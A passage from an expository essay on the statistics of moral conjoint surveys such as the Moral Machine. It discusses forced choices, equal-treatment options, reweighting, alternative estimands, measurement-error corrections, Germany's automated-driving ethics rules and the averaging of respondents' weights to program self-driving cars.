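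Another survey that de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed varied how many facts respondents saw about each candidate besides party. Belonging to the respondent's own party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 62 percentage points when respondents saw few other facts, and by about 38 points when they saw many. Most of the drop came from showing the candidates' positions on abortion and spending. Respondents had apparently used party partly as a clue to these positions, so the difference reflects missing information as well as attention.

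Some evidence suggests that the distortions may not be large. Fu and Li cite an eye-tracking study by Jenke and colleagues, in which respondents paid much less attention to each attribute as the number of attributes grew, yet the survey results were largely stable, with a few modest reversals. They also cite a comparison in which survey effects closely matched real-life effects. For the Moral Machine, the most likely distortion is in the size of the effects. In an age dilemma, the characters on the two sides differed only in age, which probably made age hard to overlook, whereas a car's sensors would seldom detect two groups that differ in only one way.

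### An answer the Moral Machine did not offer

The Moral Machine did not let visitors say that a car should ignore a person's age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how people would respond if they had that option. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched each country by age, gender and ethnicity. As planned in advance, they excluded the 647 people who failed attention checks, which left 2,352.

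Participants answered a general question about each of the Moral Machine's nine factors except species. For example, they chose whether self-driving cars should kill children to save elderly people or kill elderly people to save children. A random half had only two such answers to choose from. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

When Bigman and Gray's participants had to choose a side, the results went in the same directions as the Moral Machine's. When participants could also choose equal treatment, it was the most common answer for every factor except number. On gender, 87.7% chose to save women when they had to choose a side, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when they could. Bigman and Gray assigned participants to the two versions at random, so the groups should have had similar views. At least 85% of people like these participants would therefore save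 women in the first version and choose equal treatment in the second (87.7% + 97.9% − 100% = 85.6%).

The 87.7% is also much higher than the 56% of gender dilemmas in which Moral Machine visitors spared the females. Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, so even a slight preference for women could decide the answer. On the Moral Machine, the traffic signals and the car's course could outweigh that preference. Differences between the samples may also have contributed.

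Two further studies used American participants from an online panel. In one, with 843 people, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In the other, 89.9% of 993 participants would rather allow on the road a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, than one that also considered age, gender and status.

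In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not in the third, which made equal treatment sound better. An equally accurate third answer would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In the study with more neutral wording, the share choosing equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Wording therefore explains some of the preference for equality, but a large majority still chose equal treatment on gender, fitness and status.

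Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and chosen by something else, such as the signals. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. This is correct, but it assumes that people who want a car to ignore a feature will also ignore it when forced to choose. The overlap of at least 85% on gender shows that most do not.

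Their third reply was new data from a page that visitors could open after a session. It had a slider for each of the nine factors, which visitors could move towards either side, or to the middle for equal treatment. The site set each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier choices. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the answers leaned clearly towards humans, larger groups, the young and legal crossers. Equal treatment was the most common position for fitness, gender, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course. It was also the most common for social status, although these visitors had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices in the dilemmas may show an implicit bias that the visitors would not want a car to act on.

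The two sides still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider answers favoured the young. The two groups differed in recruitment, question wording and what they had done just before answering. The slider users had made 13 choices and saw an estimate based on those choices, which may have encouraged them to give answers close to the estimate. Neither study separates the effects of these differences.

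The Moral Machine asked people about single accidents, not about policies such as equal treatment. A car that ignores gender still has to kill someone, and must decide by the number of people, its current course or chance. Someone can consistently want cars to ignore gender and still spare the woman when asked about one accident. An AMCE from forced choices measures which way people lean when they have to choose, and researchers cannot reweight the data to find out how many would rather not have chosen by gender.

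### A third option that few people choose

Adding a third option that hardly anybody wants can change how people choose between the other two. One example is the attraction effect, in which more people choose A when the third option is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, looked for this effect in ethical decisions by showing each participant the same A and B twice, with a different third option each time.

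In the first ethical experiment, 51 students chose between rescue plans after a disaster. For example, plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B a 30% chance of saving 33. The third plan was a worse version of A one time, with a 40% chance of saving 22, and a worse version of B the other time, with a 25% chance of saving 33. Most students chose the same plan both times. When they did switch between A and B, about eight in ten switches were towards the plan whose worse version was offered. When the third plan was worse than both A and B, switches showed no such pattern.

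Two larger experiments, with 475 and 456 participants, used more varied scenarios, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail, and their results were less even. In the last experiment, about 10% of pairs of answers switched in the predicted direction and about 5% in the opposite direction, a net effect of around five percentage points. Two scenarios about workers' pay showed no effect in the second experiment but a strong one in the third, after Hao and Lewis widened the price differences between the products. Some of the unevenness may arise because people disagree about which option is worse. For example, someone who thinks stealing for a sick parent is more excusable than stealing for a sick child will not see the intended inferior option as inferior.

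Pairwise surveys avoid this effect by leaving out third options, but a car may have more than two possible paths. The share of people who prefer swerving left to staying on course could change by a few percentage points if swerving right were also possible, even if almost nobody would choose to swerve right. That shift is small compared with the Moral Machine's effect of 0.49 for age, but about as large as its effect for staying on course.

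### Who answered, and what reweighting can repair

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part and were not representative of the public. Most of those who completed the optional demographic survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The tiny standard errors do not account for this, since a larger sample of the same kind of people would be just as unrepresentative.

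The usual remedy is post-stratification, which weights respondents so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. If women are half the population but a quarter of the sample, each woman's answers count double and each man's count two-thirds. Awad and colleagues weighted their American respondents by gender, age, income and education to match the American Community Survey, a large official survey of the US population. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small effect for pedestrians over passengers.

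This check is reassuring about those four characteristics, but it could hardly have produced a large change because the differences between groups were small. If two groups' AMCEs differ by 0.1 and reweighting reduces one group's share from 75% to 50%, the overall AMCE moves by only 0.025.

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the people who took part would answer like those who did not. But a 25-year-old male graduate who enjoys answering these dilemmas may not be typical of 25-year-old male graduates. Some people who object to such choices probably closed the page, and nothing in the data identifies them. Modest self-selection would be enough to distort the smaller effects. Suppose half the population always spares pedestrians and half always spares passengers. If the first half were 22% more likely to visit the site, they would make up 55% of visitors, and the AMCE would be 0.10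 instead of zero. The published figure for pedestrians is also 0.10. An effect as large as the one for age would require far stronger self-selection. Bigman and Gray's two-answer results add some independent support for the directions of the effects, since their samples roughly matched two national populations. However, those samples also consisted of volunteers, drawn from an online panel.

### Differences between countries

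The global AMCEs average over decisions, so a country's influence depends on how many decisions its visitors made. Among the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. Countries could instead be weighted by population, but this would give more influence to some with imprecise estimates. If 101 visitors each played one session, they would have judged about 200 age dilemmas in total, and the standard error of their AMCE for age would be about 0.06, compared with 0.0008 for the global estimate.

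A global average also hides disagreement between countries. Awad and colleagues found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe; the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia; and the Southern consists of Latin America, France and some territories with historical links to France.

Preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. Preferences for pedestrians and for legal crossers were about equally strong in all three clusters. Awad and colleagues rescaled each effect by how much it varied from country to country before comparing countries, so a large gap between clusters on this scale may be modest in percentage points.

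The differences between countries correlate with other national statistics. For example, respondents in countries with greater income inequality favoured people of higher status more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. Awad and colleagues take such patterns as a sign that the data are reliable despite the self-selected sample. The patterns are good evidence that the site measured real differences between countries, but much weaker evidence about the size of any effect, because a bias that raised the preference for higher status equally in every country would not change the correlation.

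## Ways to estimate how many people hold a preference

Most researchers who run conjoint surveys want to know what people prefer. Ganter classified 61 conjoint articles that six political science journals had published or accepted since 2014. Fifty-two were about respondents' preferences, nine were about both preferences and election outcomes, and none were only about how attributes affect who gets selected. Almost all 61 articles reported AMCEs or figures derived from them.

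Political scientists have since proposed quantities for answering other questions. The table applies them to the passenger example, in which three respondents put age first and then favour passengers, while two put pedestrians first. All combinations of levels are equally likely.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value for passengers |
|---|---|---|
| AMCE | Gain in the chance of being chosen, against a random opponent | −0.05 |
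| Average feature choice probability | Chance that a passenger is chosen over a pedestrian | 45% |
| Average component preference | Average chance of being chosen over profiles with a different level, minus one half | −0.05 |
| Probability of winning | Share of contests with a pedestrian in which most respondents choose the passenger | 75% |
| Fraction preferring | Share of respondents who choose the passenger in most such contests | 60% |

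Only the fraction preferring counts people, and it is the hardest of the five to estimate.

### Direct comparisons between levels

Abramson, Koçak, Magazinnik and Strezhnev (2024) proposed the average feature choice probability, which is the probability that respondents choose a profile with one level over a profile with another, averaged over all the other attributes. *Conjoint experiments*, a chapter in the manual for the marginaleffects statistics package, shows how to calculate it from a survey about immigrants. When one applicant spoke fluent English and the other broken English, respondents chose the one with broken English 41% of the time, a gap of 19 percentage points. The AMCE for the same two levels is only −7 percentage points, because it also includes pairs in which the opponent had used an interpreter or had tried to speak English and failed.

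With three or more levels, the two quantities can point in opposite directions. Suppose a survey describes accident victims by profession, and 55% of respondents would prefer to save a nurse, then a doctor, then an executive. The other 45% would prefer to save a doctor, then an executive, then a nurse. Nothing else affects their choices, and they toss a coin when both victims have the same profession.

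| Victim | Chosen over a nurse | Chosen over a doctor | Chosen over an executive | Marginal mean | Average component preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 45% | – | 100% | 65% | +0.225 |
| Nurse | – | 55% | 55% | 53% | +0.05 |
| Executive | 45% | 0% | – | 32% | −0.275 |

The AMCE of doctors against nurses is +0.12, although most respondents would save the nurse. Doctors do better overall because everyone prefers them to executives. The average feature choice probability excludes executives. For doctors against nurses it is 45%, which here equals the share of respondents who prefer the doctor.

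This advantage disappears when an attribute has only two equally common levels. The average feature choice probability is then the AMCE plus one half, as in the passenger example, so it is below 50% whenever the AMCE is negative. The Moral Machine's figures are already close to average feature choice probabilities, since the site nearly always set the two levels against each other. For example, visitors spared the younger side in 74.5% of age dilemmas. This figure is not diluted by random opponents, but it still depends on both how many people favour the young and how strongly they do so.

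Direct comparisons also need more data. If four levels of language skill are equally common, any two particular levels appear against each other in one pair out of eight. The immigration survey had eleven professions, which make 55 possible contests. If the professions were equally common, each contest would occur in about one pair out of 60.

Ganter proposed the average component preference to describe preferences without what he calls compositional effects. For each level, researchers estimate how often respondents choose it over each other level of the same attribute, subtract one half, and average the results. This excludes pairs in which both profiles have the same level. The AMCE includes those pairs, which limits it to 1 − 1/k for an attribute with k equally common levels. Even if respondents always choose by that attribute, its AMCE can be at most 0.5 with two levels and 0.9 with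 ten. Differences between the AMCEs of attributes such as gender and profession therefore partly reflect how many levels each has.

Estimating the average component preference requires the same direct contests as estimating the average feature choice probability, and the result depends on which levels the survey includes. In the profession example, it is higher for doctors than for nurses. The measure's main use is to summarise a whole attribute. Ganter measures an attribute's importance by the range between its most and least preferred levels. In the immigration survey, applicants' job plans had the largest range and gender the smallest.

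### Counting majorities and counting people

Bansak and colleagues define the probability of winning for elections as the chance that a candidate with one level of an attribute would win a majority against a candidate with another level, when the other attributes of both are drawn at random. In a moral survey, it is the share of dilemmas in which most respondents would spare the side with a given level.

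Researchers rarely see enough answers to any one contest to tell who won. With eight two-level attributes, one of them gender, there are more than 16,000 possible contests between a man and a woman. A survey of 1,000 people who each judge 20 such pairs would provide little more than one answer per contest. The Moral Machine has the same problem, since its roughly 40 million decisions cover about 26 million distinct dilemmas.

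Bansak and colleagues suggest fitting a model that predicts each candidate's vote share in any contest, counting who would get more than half, and averaging over contests. They tested this on 1,001 invented voters with known preferences, simulating ten answers from each and repeating the survey 1,000 times. The estimates were off by less than half a percentage point on average, even when voters' preferences involved combinations of three attributes and the model allowed only for combinations of two. However, the invented voters' preferences varied smoothly around an average, and a real public split into opposed camps could be harder to model. Analysts can check whether the predicted shares match actual choices in data not used to fit the model.

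Estimating the fraction of respondents who prefer a level requires classifying each respondent. Bansak and colleagues count a voter as preferring women if they would choose the woman in more than half of all possible contests between a woman and a man. This definition is slightly broader than favouring a level, which compares only otherwise identical profiles, but the two agree for anyone whose preference is always in the same direction. In a typical survey of ten pairs, only about half set a woman against a man, so researchers must classify each person from about five answers.

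Misclassifying respondents distorts the estimate of how many people hold a preference. Suppose 80% of respondents choose the younger person in 60% of the contests between young and old, because other attributes often decide the choice, and the other 20% do so in 40% of them. The table shows what researchers would find if they classified each person by the majority of their answers.

| Answers per person | People classified correctly | Estimated share who prefer the young (true share 80%) |
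|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 61% |
| 25 | 85% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |

Estimates in Bansak and colleagues' simulations were likewise severely biased towards 50%. They conclude that researchers cannot estimate the share of people who hold a preference from ordinary conjoint data, and suggest other designs, such as asking people directly about the attribute.

The error can also make a majority look like a minority. Suppose 60% of respondents choose the passenger in 55% of contests and the other 40% always choose the pedestrian. With five answers each, only 59% of the first group would be classified correctly, so only 36% of all respondents would appear to favor passengers. An intense minority distorts this estimate much as it distorts the AMCE, unless each person answers many more questions.

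### Finding groups that differ

Many researchers instead look for differences between groups. The simplest method is to compare AMCEs between groups, such as religious and secular respondents, but the result depends on which level is the baseline. Suppose religious respondents choose children in 60% of contests, adults in 50% and elderly people in 40%, while secular respondents choose them in 60%, 60% and 30%. With elderly people as the baseline, the AMCE for children is 0.20 among religious respondents and 0.30 among secular ones. This could be misread as secular people caring more about children, but both groups choose children equally often and differ only over adults and elderly people. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley therefore recommend comparing marginal means. Marginal means need no more data than AMCEs, but each is still an average within its group.

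Researchers must also decide in advance which groups to compare. In the immigration survey, 1,407 Americans each judged five pairs of applicants, and the original analysis split these respondents in 13 ways, including by education, party, income and age. Thirteen independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 49% chance of producing at least one false positive if there were no real differences. Goplerud, Imai and Pashley (2022), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments*, also point out that such splits cannot show how several characteristics work together.

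Their alternative infers the groups from respondents' choices. The model assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own pattern of effects, and estimates those patterns along with each respondent's probability of belonging to each group. It also estimates how that probability depends on characteristics such as party, education and a score for prejudice against Hispanic people. Because there are more than 1.4 million possible applicants, it merges levels that seem to have the same effect. One group with relatively high prejudice appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries such as Iraq.

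This method suits a population with distinct camps, such as people who always spare pedestrians and people who always spare passengers, because it can estimate the size of each camp. It is less informative if preferences vary gradually, because the boundaries between groups then depend partly on the model. With five answers per person, the estimates also depend heavily on which characteristics researchers measured.

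*How to Recover Individual Preferences From Conjoint Experiments*, a summary of Zhirkov's work, describes another method, which estimates marginal component effects for each respondent and so shows how preferences vary across the sample. The number of answers each person gives again limits what can be estimated. The eight attributes in Bansak and colleagues' simulations have 22 levels in total, which makes 14 separate effects once each attribute has a baseline, so ten choices from one person cannot determine them all.

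Robinson and Duch (2022) deal with this shortage by pooling information across respondents. They fit many small decision trees to everyone's choices, predict how each respondent would choose if one attribute changed, and average the predicted changes for each person. Two people with the same recorded characteristics get similar estimates even if they disagree, so the spread of the estimates can understate the real disagreement. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) compares several statistical and machine-learning methods of this kind and adds one that rarely reports false interactions when only a modest number of factors affect people's decisions.

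Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) propose a structural estimator, which starts from a model of how people choose. Such models usually assume that each person attaches a value to every level, adds up the values for each option and picks the option with the higher total, with some error. Once researchers know how the values vary between people, they can calculate any quantity, including the share who favour a level. The result depends on the model's assumptions. As the example of single-issue respondents and identical weighers showed, two very different populations can produce the same share of choices in every possible pair. With one answer per person, the assumptions would determine which population the estimator found.

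### Whether an attribute matters to anyone

A near-zero AMCE can mean that an attribute matters to nobody or that its effects cancel out. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* offers a test of whether the attribute matters in any way, to any respondent or in any combination. Researchers choose a measure of how strongly the attribute is related to the choices, such as how much it helps a machine-learning model predict them. They redraw the attribute's levels at random many times, using the survey's own probabilities and leaving the answers and everything else unchanged, and recalculate the measure each time. If the attribute did not matter, the real data would look like one of the redrawn datasets. The p-value is essentially the share of datasets, counting the real one, in which the measure is at least as large as in the real data.

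The test is valid whatever model the researchers use, because the designers know the probabilities, but it may miss real effects if the model is poor. It showed that respondents distinguished between Mexican and European applicants in the immigration survey, and that gender mattered in a survey about candidates for Congress, although the AMCEs had shown little difference in either case.

*A Formal Test for Attribute Attendance in Conjoint Experiments* describes software that computes a p-value for each level to test whether respondents, on average, paid attention to it. Its example is a shopper with a peanut allergy, who rules out every snack with peanuts before considering anything else.

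Neither test shows how many people care about an attribute or which level they favour. Both can also miss an even split. If half the respondents always spare passengers, half always spare pedestrians, and the two groups don't otherwise differ, one answer per person gives the same pattern as if everyone were indifferent. The redrawing test could detect the split if each person answered several questions and the test used a measure of how consistently each person chose. A small effect such as the Moral Machine's 0.06 for staying on course could be tested this way, since most visitors judged several dilemmas.

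### Answers that change when the question comes back

All these methods assume respondents' answers are accurate, but people often answer the same question differently a few minutes later. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published political science surveys with new American respondents. After five pairs, respondents saw the first pair again with the positions of the two profiles swapped. They chose the same profile 77% of the time on average (73% to 81% across the surveys), compared with the 50% expected from random choice. None of the 9,472 people in the wider project reported noticing the repetition.

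The averages were much steadier than individuals' answers. Clayton and colleagues recalculated 170 AMCEs from the eight surveys, and within a typical survey the new and old figures correlated at 0.9. Random mistakes largely cancel out in a big sample, but they make the estimated effects consistently too small.

To correct this, Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a definite preference in every pair and reports the opposite with some probability τ. The person gives the same answer twice if both reports are right or both are wrong. If r is the share of repeated answers that match, then

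r = (1 − τ)² + τ², which gives 1 − 2τ = √(2r − 1)

Errors shrink every AMCE by the factor 1 − 2τ, which equals √(2r − 1), so dividing the observed AMCE by √(2r − 1) corrects for them. With r = 0.77, τ is about 13% and the corrected effects are 36% larger, so an AMCE of 0.10 becomes 0.136.

The correction never changes the sign of an overall AMCE, but it can change which of two groups has the larger one. Suppose one group has an AMCE of 0.10 and gives the same answer to a repeated question 90% of the time, while another has an AMCE of 0.09 and does so 70% of the time. The corrected values are 0.11 and 0.14.

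The same formula estimates how many people prefer each profile in a single pair. In the earlier comparison of single-issue respondents and identical weighers, 60% of each population spared the person with attribute A over the person with B. The single-issue respondents repeated their answers 90% of the time and the weighers 52%. The corrected share for A is 61% for the single-issue respondents and 100% for the weighers. Both figures are about right, because the single-issue respondents are divided, while every weigher leans slightly towards A.

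The correction fails if the two sides make errors at different rates. In the earlier example, 60% of respondents choose passengers in 55% of contests and the other 40% always choose pedestrians. If all of them judge one pair twice with those probabilities, passengers get 33% of the choices, and 70% of respondents give the same answer both times. The corrected share for passengers is 23%, further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 33%. Clayton and colleagues assume that errors are unrelated to preferences, but that assumption would be false if the majority's preference were weak and the minority's strong.

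Clayton and colleagues also found no sign that errors depended much on which attributes respondents saw, except in artificial surveys designed to produce such differences. In moral surveys, errors may depend more on the choice. Judging by how often participants in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study kept to their usual answer, one person's two answers to the same pair would differ at most about 2% of the time for easy pairs and up to about a quarter of the time for pairs with real conflicts. The upper figure for hard pairs is close to the 23% that Clayton and colleagues found in political surveys, but a single error rate for a whole moral survey would be too high for the easy pairs and too low for the hard ones.

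The kidney studies concerned patients rather than accident victims, and their participants had far more practice than most survey respondents. Clayton and colleagues found that people answer complex questions less consistently. In a survey repeated after about a week, 79.5% of choices between two candidates matched the earlier answers, compared with 87% to 97% for ordinary questions on policy and party. Simpler moral questions may likewise get more consistent answers.

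### A survey that could measure a majority preference

To find out whether most people favour a level, researchers should show each person profiles that differ only in that attribute. A mild preference can then decide the answer, because nothing else competes with it. A survey with three two-level attributes is small enough for each person to judge every pair. Take passengers or pedestrians, young or old, and legal or illegal crossing, with the signals applying only to the pedestrians' side replaced by a simpler attribute such as one life or two, since passengers do not cross the road. The eight profiles make 28 pairs:

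- Twelve pairs differ in one attribute, four for each attribute. These measure which level a person favours.
- Twelve pairs differ in two attributes and four differ in all three. These show what happens when preferences conflict, and so how intense they are.

Asking each pair twice takes 56 questions, slightly fewer than the 60 that participants in the kidney studies answered in one session. Researchers could ask each pair once in each of two sessions a week apart, shuffling the order of the pairs and swapping the sides. Each person would give eight answers about passengers and pedestrians with all else equal. Someone who answers against a steady preference one time in ten would be misclassified, or tied at four answers each, less than 1% of the time.

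Researchers can also use the repeated pairs to estimate a separate error rate for each kind of question and each group of respondents. Because people may choose differently with practice, researchers should compare the two sessions before combining them. They should also offer half the respondents a third answer, that the attribute should make no difference, as Bigman and Gray did.

The sample can be small if it is representative. With 1,000 randomly chosen people, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about three percentage points. Researchers could not ask each person about every possible pair in the Moral Machine, because its nine factors would make 512 profiles and more than 130,000 pairs even with only two levels each. They could instead test each factor in four settings, using pairs that differ only in that factor. Asking about each pair twice would take 72 questions. The researchers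 would have to choose the settings, and people whose preferences depend on the setting might answer differently in others. For each factor, researchers should report both the share of respondents who favour a level in most of the four settings and the share who favour it in all four.

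## Using survey averages to set or judge machine behaviour

Researchers have used averages from moral surveys to advise policymakers, to work out how a machine should choose, and to score the choices of language models. Advising them about public acceptance requires knowing how many people would object to a rule. A machine needs an instruction for every case it may meet, and scoring a language model against the average is useful only if the average is worth matching.

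### Advice to policymakers

Awad and colleagues argued that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should handle dilemmas, the agreement would be useless if citizens disliked it and kept their ordinary cars. They called the preferences for sparing humans, larger groups and the young "essential building blocks for machine ethics, or at least essential topics" for policymakers. The weaker claim, that these preferences are essential topics, needs little evidence, because an AMCE far from zero shows that an attribute affected many choices. To be building blocks, however, they should be rules that people accept, which the dilemmas did not test.

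Awad and colleagues also limited their claims. They told policymakers not to treat the answers of self-selected visitors as the final word, and wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of ethical policy. But they ended by hoping that communities would decide what is right and make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". A car could not follow them using the nine averages alone. For example, the AMCEs of 0.49 for the young and 0.51 for larger groups are not enough to decide whether to spare one child or two elderly people.

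Awad and colleagues concluded that differences between individuals were "not essential information for policymakers", because no effect changed direction between demographic groups. But comparing groups cannot reveal opposing rules within each group, which a policymaker would want to know about. The researchers themselves noted that visitors could weigh all nine factors or adopt a simple rule, such as always letting the car drive on.

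In Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed*, Awad describes the main preferences as "to some degree universally agreed upon", though the degree varies between groups and countries. Averages that lean the same way in many countries are weaker evidence of agreement than this suggests, because a large minority, or even a majority, in each country can hold the opposite preference.

Awad and colleagues predicted a strong public backlash if a self-driving car sacrificed children. The Moral Machine provides some support for this, since respondents spared the younger side in 74.5% of age dilemmas. However, many of those dilemmas set adults against elderly people, and respondents chose an outcome rather than reacting to a car's choice. Someone who would spare the child may still accept that the car had no good option. Forecasting backlash would require a survey that describes what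 the car did and asks how people feel about it.

### The German rules

Germany had official guidelines for automated driving before the Moral Machine results appeared. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert group appointed by the federal transport minister, published 20 rules in June of that year. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car industry executives and a bishop. According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted an action plan in August to implement the rules.

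The table sets the commission's rules on accidents beside the closest Moral Machine results.

| The commission's rule | What Moral Machine respondents did |
|---|---|
| Cars must accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people | Spared humans over an equal number of pets in 79% of dilemmas |
| General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | Spared the larger group in 75.5% |
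| Cars must not distinguish people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | Spared the younger side in 74.5%, the fitter in 58% and females in 56% |
| People involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not | Spared pedestrians over passengers in 55% |

Awad and colleagues found that survey respondents clearly agreed with the German ethics commission on automated driving that humans should be spared over animals. But the commission gave human life absolute priority, so that preventing one human injury would justify harming any number of animals. The survey's species dilemmas always had as many humans as pets, so their average doesn't show whether respondents would still favour humans if more animals were at risk.

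Awad and colleagues saw a clear clash between public preferences and the commission's ban on using age. They did not conclude that policymakers should follow those preferences, but wrote that a government that gave children no special status would have to explain why. A person can, however, spare the child in a forced choice and still support the ban. In the more neutral wording of Bigman and Gray's survey, 61% of participants chose to ignore age when offered that option.

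The commission and the respondents may differ more over people who did not create the risk. If passengers count as involved and pedestrians as uninvolved, the commission's rule always protects pedestrians, while respondents spared them only slightly more often than not. Awad and colleagues questioned how well this rule would carry over to other countries, because respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. But that finding concerns illegal crossing, and the preference for pedestrians over passengers was about equally strong in all three clusters of countries.

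The commission also doubted that anyone should program such choices. It held that a decision between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour, and that designers cannot standardise it in advance. Its first demand was that cars avoid dilemmas, through better brakes and sensors, defensive driving, and limits on where the cars operate. A survey whose scenarios begin after the brakes have failed cannot measure support for this approach.

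The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project. As Paulo and colleagues report, he compares it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of the Moral Machine team, replies that nobody meant to decide what ought to happen by polling. He thinks citizens should have had a chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. Paulo and colleagues reject Harris's total dismissal, arguing that a democracy may let public preferences inform its laws as long as it respects constitutional rights. They think a majority's judgement matters unless the majority targets an identifiable minority, as when a population that is 70% elderly votes for cars to spare the elderly.

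This defence relies on knowing what the majority prefers and who belongs to it, and an AMCE alone establishes neither. The demographic breakdown slightly eases the worry about targeting. Most people who completed the survey were in their twenties or thirties, so they could have been favouring people their own age, but older visitors also tended to favour the young.

### One set of weights for each respondent

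Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), a group that included several members of the Moral Machine team, proposed a procedure that would let a car choose in any dilemma. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, describe and analyse it. It has four steps:

1. Describe each possible outcome by a list of numbers, one for each feature.
2. For each respondent, find a weight for every feature, so that the outcomes they chose get higher totals than those they rejected.
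3. Average the weights over all respondents.
4. When a dilemma occurs, calculate the total for each outcome with the average weights and choose the higher one.

Suppose that, of the five respondents in the earlier passenger example, the three who put age first have a weight of 2 for youth and 1 for being a passenger, and the two who put pedestrians first have a weight of 1 for youth and −2 for being a passenger. The average weights are 1.6 for youth and −0.2 for being a passenger, so a car using them would spare the young and, when ages are equal, the pedestrians. Three of the five would have spared the passengers in that case, so averaging weights can override a majority just as the AMCE can.

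Another problem with averaging weights, which the AMCE avoids, is that different weights can produce the same choices but different averages. Suppose the first three people had weights of 2 for age and 1.9 for passengers, and the other two had 1.9 and −2. All five would rank the four kinds of people as before, so every answer in the survey would be the same. But the average weight for passengers would be +0.34 instead of −0.2, and the car would now spare passengers when ages are equal. A statistical model can narrow down the weights using how often people waver between two outcomes, but this doesn't work for someone who follows a fixed rule and so never wavers.

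### How often a minority gets its way

Feffer and colleagues studied the averaging step on its own. They imagined a population made up of a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group having the same weights. They scaled each person's weights so that the squares add up to 1, which stops anyone from gaining influence by reporting larger numbers. They also assumed that the differences between two outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, so that no feature or combination of features is more common than another.

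Each person's list of weights can be drawn as an arrow. The share of cases in which two people disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180°, so they never disagree at 0°, disagree in half of all cases at 90°, and always disagree at 180°.

The arrow for the average weights lies between the two groups' arrows, nearer to the majority's. When the groups disagree, the minority gets its way in the cases where the average also disagrees with the majority. Its share of contested cases is therefore the angle between the average and the majority, divided by the angle between the two groups. If the minority makes up a share α of the population and the groups' arrows are an angle φ apart, then

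minority's share of contested cases = β / φ, where tan β = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The table gives this share for minorities of three sizes.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in which they disagree | A minority of 10% wins | A minority of 30% wins | A minority of 40% wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 9% | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 2% | 13% | 26% |

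The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. At 180° it wins nothing, because its arrow shortens the majority's without changing its direction. Feffer and colleagues assumed identical members within each group to keep the mathematics simple. They expect the problem to persist when members differ, but their calculation does not cover that case.

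### Why an intense minority can still decide an AMCE

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that an intense minority can determine the sign of an AMCE, because that finding concerns one attribute, while Feffer and colleagues count whole decisions. Both can hold for the same five people. As vectors, the majority's weights (2, 1) and the minority's weights (1, −2) are equally long and at 90° to each other. The minority of 40% made the average weight for passengers negative, and so decided how the car treats passengers when ages are equal. Yet if differences between outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, the same average weights agree with the minority in only 37% of the cases where the two groups disagree.

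How often the minority wins also depends on the mix of scenarios. The four kinds of people in the example make six pairs, and the two groups disagree about three of them. In two of those three, the ages are equal, so the average weights favour the pedestrian and the minority wins. The minority wins two-thirds of the contested pairs, more than its share of the population. Exact ties on the majority's most important attribute are common in surveys with a few two-level attributes, but they never occur in the model that Feffer and colleagues used.

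The two methods also average different things. An AMCE averages choices, so a respondent's influence on an attribute depends on how often that attribute decides what they choose. The procedure that Feffer and colleagues analyse averages weights, and the fixed length gives each person the same total influence to spread across the features. Without it, people with larger weights would have more influence. If 60% of people gave passengers a weight of +0.5 and 40% gave them −1, and no other feature mattered, the average would be −0.1 and every decision would match the minority's preference. In many models of choice, people who answer more consistently have larger weights, so averaging the weights without adjustment would give those people more influence.

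### When people answer strategically

If people choose their answers to influence the car, the minority does worse than if everyone answers truthfully. Feffer and colleagues proved that, whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average match the majority's true preferences.

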